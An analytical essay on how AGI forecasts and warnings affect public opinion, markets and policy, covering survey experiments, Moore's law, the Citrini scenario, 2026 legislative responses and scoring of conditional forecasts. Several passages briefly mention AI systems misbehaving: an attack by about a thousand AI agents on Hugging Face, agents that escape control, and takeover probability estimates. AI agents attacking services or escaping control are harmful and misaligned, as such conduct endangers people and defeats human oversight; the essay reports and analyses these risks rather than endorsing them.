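People may believe a warning and do nothing about it. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages Americans thought would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

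Each of the 1,063 respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best overall, and those about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't show how strongly any of the six themes moved people. The result also depends on the particular messages used. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and better-written messages about extinction might have ranked higher. Trippenbach and colleagues work for a foundation, a campaign agency and a think tank, and they wrote the paper to advise campaigners. They were already arguing that campaigners should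 talk about more immediate harms, though the rankings came from respondents' choices.

The test didn't require anyone to act, and people often say they will act when they won't. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) measured both intentions and actions in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they gave 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy the chance to support a petition about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only around 3% of the sample followed the link and signed.

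Battiston and colleagues also randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and the economy, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the balanced statement also made people about three points less willing to sign a petition, as did the optimistic one.

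Menon and Zhang found no change in policy views, whereas Battiston and colleagues found a clear one. Their experiment was much larger, and its pessimistic statement promised policies to protect workers, as a politician would. People may find it easier to support intervention when somebody has just proposed it than when they have only read a forecast. The survey questions also differed. Battiston and colleagues found the clearest effects when they asked whether politicians should intervene at all, and support for particular policies followed the statements less closely.

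### Whether a story of disaster changes the date

The table shows what the four main studies found about each outcome. A dash means that the published account gives no result.

| Study | Expected date | Judged likelihood of harm | Worry | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | – | Belief that AI could cause catastrophe rose by about a quarter point out of five | – | – |
| Menon and Zhang | Little change in when people expected job losses | – | Concern about unemployment rose with the three dates combined | No change |
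| Kestin and Soares | – | Mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% | – | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | – | – | – | Extinction was the least motivating of six themes |

Only Menon and Zhang asked about dates, and their texts described lost jobs rather than a catastrophe. No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading a failure scenario changes when people expect AGI. Claims that stories like *AI 2027* have made the public expect AGI sooner, or dismiss it as science fiction, are therefore guesses.

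Asking people how likely an AI catastrophe is within a fixed period can't show whether a story has made them think catastrophe is more likely overall or will come sooner. Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that AI will ever cause a catastrophe and thinks half of that chance falls within the next ten years. Asked about the next ten years, they will say 10%. If a story raises their answer to 12%, they may now see a 24% chance overall, with half of it still in the next ten years. Or they may still see a 20% chance overall but think 60% of it falls in those ten years.

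The indirect evidence suggests the effect could go in either direction. Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, as Carroll's experiments with students showed, so a story set in 2027 might make an early date feel more natural. But Menon and Zhang's participants mostly kept their own dates when they read that experts had earlier ones. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes a story of very rapid progress feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss.

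Menon and Zhang's result is the most relevant because they ran a randomised experiment and asked participants about timing. It suggests that a short text is unlikely to have a large effect. A long, vivid story might have a larger effect, but far fewer people will finish one.

Researchers could test the public for this effect with the same kind of randomised experiment that could test forecasters. If the stories people read varied both the date of AGI and whether things went well or badly, the results would show which of the two had changed participants' expected dates.

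### Five headlines and years of news

All these experiments were brief, while the public has been reading about AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The total effect of that coverage could be much larger than that of five headlines, but the small effects can't simply add up. If every five headlines added a quarter point and the effect never wore off, a person at the bottom of a five-point scale would reach the top after 80 headlines. Regular news readers have probably seen more than that, and most have not become certain of catastrophe. The effect must fade, shrink with repetition or be offset by other news.

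If the effect of warnings shrinks with repetition, the experiments underestimate the overall effect of the coverage. By 2024, the people in Hoes and Gilardi's control group had lived through more than a year of prominent warnings, including a 2023 statement about extinction signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The experiment measured only the effect of five more headlines on people who had probably already seen many.

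The Harvard results give mixed support to the idea that years of exposure steadily raise people's estimates. Newcomers changed their estimates most after the talk. But before it, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments gave much the same estimates as people who had heard little. If exposure steadily raised estimates, the well-informed should have started higher. After the talk, newcomers' estimates tended to be higher than those of people who knew the subject well. A first encounter with the arguments may have a strong effect that later wears off. Newcomers who choose to attend a talk with such an alarming title may also be unusually worried already.

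Polls that track opinion over time show mixed results. Pew Research Center found that 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025 and 52% a year later, a change small enough to be sampling error. The public group on LEAP barely changed its view of AI's importance over nine months of rapid progress. Young adults' opinions changed much more. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

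Warnings were common throughout those years, so they don't easily explain why young people's opinion hardly changed at first and then worsened quickly. Young adults use chatbots the most, and some are looking for their first job. Their own experience may have affected their opinion more than anything they read about extinction.

There is less evidence about how warnings affect when people expect AGI. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* found that between 2021 and 2023, Americans came to expect more harm from AI and expected sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings, to arrive sooner. By 2023 the median American expected it within five years. This isn't a forecast of AGI, because a sentient AI might not be able to do most intellectual work. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, shortly before the best-known warnings. Using a chatbot that could hold a conversation gave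 people good reason to expect sentient AI sooner, whether or not they had read any warnings.

Public attention to AI can also respond more to events than to warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches measure interest rather than belief, but they suggest that most people did not look further into the warnings about extinction.

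A longer experiment could separate the effect of warnings from that of AI progress. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive a weekly selection of AI news for six months, with or without stories about catastrophe, and ask them for dates and probabilities at the beginning and end. Both groups would see the same new products and the same changes at work, so a difference between them would come from the stories. Asking again six months later would show whether the difference lasted.

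## How forecasts and warnings can change what happens

A forecast can affect the event it predicts, which is called reflexivity. This can happen even if most of the public ignores the forecast, because some of its readers run governments, investment funds or AI companies. Vice President JD Vance, for example, read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted event more likely because people act on it. A sound bank can fail if enough depositors hear that it will and take their money out. A self-defeating forecast makes the event less likely. Drivers who hear that a motorway will be jammed take another road, and the motorway stays clear.

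A warning can also be useful without changing the event. A flood warning doesn't stop the flood, but it can save lives by giving people time to leave. Similarly, a warning about AGI could lead to safety work that makes AGI less dangerous without changing when it arrives.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He predicted that this would continue, and in 1975 he revised the period to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how his observation became an industry target. The Semiconductor Industry Association built its technology roadmaps around it, so companies, investors and governments could plan for the same dates. In 1996 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

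Nobody knows how fast chips would have improved without the target. If doubling had taken three years instead of two, chips would have improved about 100-fold over 20 years instead of about 1,000-fold. The evidence that the forecast had some effect is unusually good, because companies wrote it into their plans. But a target can't remove physical limits. Progress slowed in the 2010s as components approached the size of atoms, even though the industry had strong reasons to keep up.

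AGI forecasts differ by decades, and no industry body has turned one into a shared schedule, so they probably coordinate companies much less than Moore's law did. Individual companies do set targets. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI has since announced the intern, but that doesn't show whether the goal made it arrive sooner.

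### Money, talent and the race

Sarma and colleagues expect optimistic forecasts to attract funding and talent, which could bring AGI closer. Probably the best-documented case involves Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for years and wanted to delay it. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

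Altman co-founded OpenAI, so his account is evidence that Yudkowsky's work helped lead to its founding, not just that it came first. But the account is a short, teasing post by one person, and the other founders may have had different reasons. Yudkowsky's influence seems to have come more from persuading people that AGI was possible and important than from forecasting any particular date.

An early date can also support an argument for racing. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and would bring a decisive military advantage, so the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the effort to eventually become a government project. Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. The timing doesn't show that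 the essay led to the recommendation, since the commission had been worried about Chinese technology for years.

Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund named after the essay. This links his forecast to money more directly, though the fund's backers could expect AI to be profitable without believing AGI will arrive by 2027.

The argument for racing to build AGI doesn't depend on a forecast that it will arrive soon. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies asked the industry to slow down, and President Trump refused. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also said that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). So he wanted to win the race even though he dismissed the most alarming claims about where it leads.

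Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project both took AGI by 2027 seriously, but he wanted America to win the race to build it, while they want to prevent a race. The effect of publishing an early date therefore depends on whether readers think anyone could control AGI and whether they expect rivals to stop. An early date may also prompt a response that neither side wants. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that a government that really believed in superintelligence would take over the AI companies.

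### Warnings and rules

Warnings about AI and proposals to restrict it multiplied in the second half of 2026. In July, the AI Futures Project published its plan for a slowdown. By mid-September, fears about AI had become a heated issue in the American midterm elections, according to *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). A week later, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

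The briefing probably didn't cause the bill. Drafting a law that creates a government department takes longer than a week, and Sanders was already worried enough to organise the briefing. He may have hoped it would win over his colleagues.

Legislators were also reacting to an attack by about a thousand AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Daniel Kokotajlo discussed the attack at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Without it, fewer people might have listened to the same warnings. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive and thought significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

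Politicians sometimes cite warnings as their reason for acting. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quotes a congresswoman who asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry. Her question is better evidence that warnings influence politicians than the mere fact that warnings came before action, but she may have wanted regulation anyway and used the warnings to argue for it.

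A critic of AI warnings may still adopt a policy that responds to them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in October that alarmism without solutions was not leadership. He also said that the United States would propose a system with China for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

Warnings can also build support for the wrong rules. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, supports some preparation now, partly because a political backlash to AI could produce badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

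#### What the forecasters asked for

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028, and asked the government to intervene. He wanted the companies to be much more open. METR had investigated only one of several incidents at OpenAI, and the company had given it six days on site.

He also proposed moving computing power away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half of theirs on it, by the estimates he cited, and he suggested cutting that to perhaps 10%. If total computing power stayed the same, AI research would have about a fifth as much as before. With the same labour, that would reduce research effort to about 48% of its previous level, according to the formula Ryan Greenblatt uses.

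Six weeks later, Lifland and colleagues likewise published their 2027 forecast and their call for a pause together.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave a similar warning that week at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that the chance of an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the real chance is lower because governments will sharply slow development. Hinton told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

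Christiano gave two other figures that month, which are easy to confuse. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The one-in-three figure is the chance that AI could have this capability, not that it will use it.

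Calls to halt the race grew over the next two weeks. But around the same time, METR published its report on Anthropic, and Meta's chief said that superintelligence was arriving, so the effect of the lectures is impossible to separate from the effects of those events.

#### A plan as a target

*AI 2040: Plan A* is meant to help bring about an AI slowdown by describing one, much as Moore's law helped bring about the progress in chips that it predicted. Its writers call the plan plausible enough to aim for, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list and a positive vision. American and Chinese officials might find it easier to agree on a plan if they already had the same one in mind.

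The incentives are different, though. A chip company that fell behind the curve lost customers, but a country or company that secretly broke an agreement to slow down might take the lead. The plan therefore includes ways to verify the slowdown and requires AI companies to publish everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing the plan can help governments coordinate, but it does not remove the temptation to cheat. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending the right policy even if the audience would probably not listen.

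### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A forecaster can sometimes account for how readers may act on a forecast. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. Suppose also that everyone trusts the forecaster so much that the chance of a slowdown equals the probability of AGI the forecaster publishes.

| Published chance of AGI by the end of 2028 | Chance of a slowdown | Actual chance of AGI |
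|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

Only a forecast of 40% is still correct after publication. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that election forecasters could in principle find a forecast that stays correct, as long as voters' response changed smoothly with the forecast.

The table also shows why accuracy and influence can conflict. A forecaster who wanted to stop AGI would do best to publish 100%, as long as people kept believing it. Forecasters can partly avoid this conflict by publishing two numbers, such as a 60% chance if nobody intervenes and a 40% chance overall. Readers would then know both how dangerous inaction is and what to expect.

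### Late dates and delay

Late forecasts could delay regulation, since a government that expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to write rules for it now. Sarma and colleagues suggest that pessimism about progress may reduce investment or cause complacency. Less investment would slow AI down and make a late forecast self-fulfilling. The forecast could instead be self-defeating if complacency about rules left companies free to go faster.

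Some people argue for putting the subject off. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. Governments continued to discuss the subject, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety five months later.

Trump's remarks in September 2026 are a more recent case of disbelief accompanying inaction. He denied downplaying the risk, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). His disbelief may have led him to reject a slowdown, but it is at least as likely that he already opposed one because of competition with China and so had little patience for the warnings. There is no good case of a government delaying because forecasts put AGI far off. One would be hard to find, because officials rarely announce decisions not to prepare.

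### The Citrini scenario

Share prices respond within hours, so a forecast's effects are easier to detect in markets. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%. Citrini labelled it a "scenario, not a prediction", according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*.

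American shares fell on the Monday. The television station KQ2 reported falls in the shares of three companies named in the memo, and of IBM, whose shares fell for a different reason.

| | Fall on 23 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1% |
| DoorDash (named in the memo) | 6.6% |
| American Express (named) | 7.2% |
| KKR, a private equity firm (named) | 8.9% |
| IBM (after Anthropic said its AI could help to modernise old business software) | 13.2% |

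The fall in the whole index is weak evidence, because Trump had raised his new global tariff from 10% to 15% that Saturday. The Associated Press's *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (2026) attributed the fall to both the tariffs and fears about AI. An analyst cited in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* considered AI the main reason for the morning's losses.

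The timing gives his view a little support. According to Sosnick's *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (2026), the index opened almost flat and briefly rose before fears about AI spread from software companies to financial ones. Traders had known the tariff rate since Saturday. The memo had been public since Sunday, but an essay takes longer to spread than news of a tariff rate.

The named companies provide better evidence. They fell about six to eight percentage points further than the index, and tariffs don't obviously hurt a food delivery service more than most other businesses. ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reports that Uber, Mastercard and Visa also fell after the memo named them. These falls are hard to explain without the memo, though journalists may have picked the companies that fell furthest. A proper test would compare every named company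 with similar companies that the memo left out.

A piece of fiction probably did move some share prices, but that did not make its story come true, which would have required falling shares to lead to lower spending and mass unemployment. Goldman Sachs estimated that a 10% fall in share prices, sustained through the second quarter, would reduce American growth in 2026 by about half a percentage point, according to *People are getting fake news on their phones* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, a lasting 1% fall would reduce growth by about 0.05 points.

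The memo also prompted replies, which can weaken a forecast's effect. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes one from the trading firm Citadel Securities, which pointed out that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. The firm also argued that very rapid automation would increase demand for computing power and raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks.

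### Advertising and distraction

Some critics think that warnings of catastrophe help the companies that build AI. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise promote the same exaggerated idea of what AI can do. They think this draws attention away from harms such as surveillance and bad working conditions. Trump's allies also call the companies' warnings self-serving, but draw the opposite conclusion about regulation.

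The events of 2026 do not fit well with the claim that warnings weaken the case for regulation. Legislators who repeated the warnings wanted to ban superintelligence. Even if the warnings were advertisements, they also turned some powerful people against the companies. Nextgov reported that Senator Jon Ossoff used his victory speech in November to attack the "titans of Silicon Valley" for digging bunkers while warning of human extinction.

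The claim about investment is more plausible. The Citrini memo frightened people by describing extremely capable AI, and investors sold shares in companies that such AI might replace. The sales don't show that investors put the money into AI companies.

Many people who warn about AI have no obvious financial stake in the companies building it. Stuart Russell is a professor at Berkeley, and Hinton left Google in 2023. Bengio, a professor in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report (2026), whose advisory panel includes representatives nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. People without shares can still have a stake in their reputation or in funding for safety research. Christiano is a harder case because he has just joined OpenAI's board. But he also wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets, and he seems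 unlikely to be saying so to promote OpenAI, since it would have to stop too.

The philosopher Huw Price offers a different reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Anyone who dismisses the danger therefore needs to be extremely sure that it is not real, and Price doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to be that sure.

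One objection to Price's principle is that any fantasy would deserve attention if its imagined disaster were bad enough. Price answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. The principle is a good reason to investigate the warnings, but it doesn't show that they are right or that a particular policy would help.

Price responds to the concern that warnings about future harms distract from present ones by asking why people can't worry about both, since good regulation has to deal with both. The survey experiments on whether warnings distract the public gave inconsistent results, and nobody has run a similar test on legislators, whose time is much more limited. Some measures would address both kinds of harm. If outside investigators had better access to AI companies, as Kokotajlo wants, they could look for biased decisions as well as agents that escape control.

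Kokotajlo also suggested testing whether the companies mean what they say about slowing down by checking whether their progress towards automating AI research slows. He testified that they had not yet slowed meaningfully, and METR estimated that Anthropic was going about twice as fast in October as before. This gives the critics some support, but a company might sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because it would lose its lead.

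### Scoring a forecast that people acted on

In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if governments don't intervene, and a sceptic gives it 20%. Governments then intervene in January 2028, and AGI does not arrive that year.

A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. If both forecasts are treated as unconditional, the forecaster scores 0.6², or 0.36, and the sceptic scores 0.2², or 0.04. The sceptic looks far better, even if governments intervened only because they believed the forecaster.

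That score would be unfair because the 60% applied only if governments did nothing, so the forecast should not be scored. But a forecaster could then excuse any failed prediction by pointing to some new rule, so the forecast needs to define in advance what counts as an intervention. The condition that Lifland and colleagues use, "No substantial deliberate slowdown", is open to interpretation. A three-month pause could extend the deadline by three months, while a ten-year ban would cancel the question.

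Forecasts can still be scored on the period before the intervention. If the forecaster had given AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and the sceptic had given it 5%, its failure to arrive by then would favour the sceptic by 95 to 75. That evidence is weak, but government action did not affect it.

Forecasts of smaller milestones are more informative. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, AI revenue, the speed-up from AI and public opinion. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the group's August model underestimated this year's acceleration. That error would count against the model regardless of what governments do in 2027.

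The intervention can test the forecast. If governments cut research computing power to a fifth, a forecaster who uses Greenblatt's formula should expect research effort to fall by about half. If AI improved just as fast afterwards, the forecaster would have been wrong about what drives progress, and the original 60% would deserve less trust too.

It may also help to look at places where nobody intervened. Before 2000, governments and companies spent heavily to stop computers failing when the date changed, and little went wrong. Sceptics pointed out that countries that spent much less also had few problems. Others replied that those countries relied less on computers, or used software that others had already repaired. The same difficulty would arise with AI, because a country outside an agreement might be years behind or might depend on imported chips and models.

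Finally, the forecaster could have given a probability that governments would intervene and an overall probability of AGI by the end of 2028, both of which could be scored normally. Fast progress makes intervention more likely, so scoring forecasts only when no government intervenes would over-represent years of slow progress, and people who expected rapid progress would score worse than they should.
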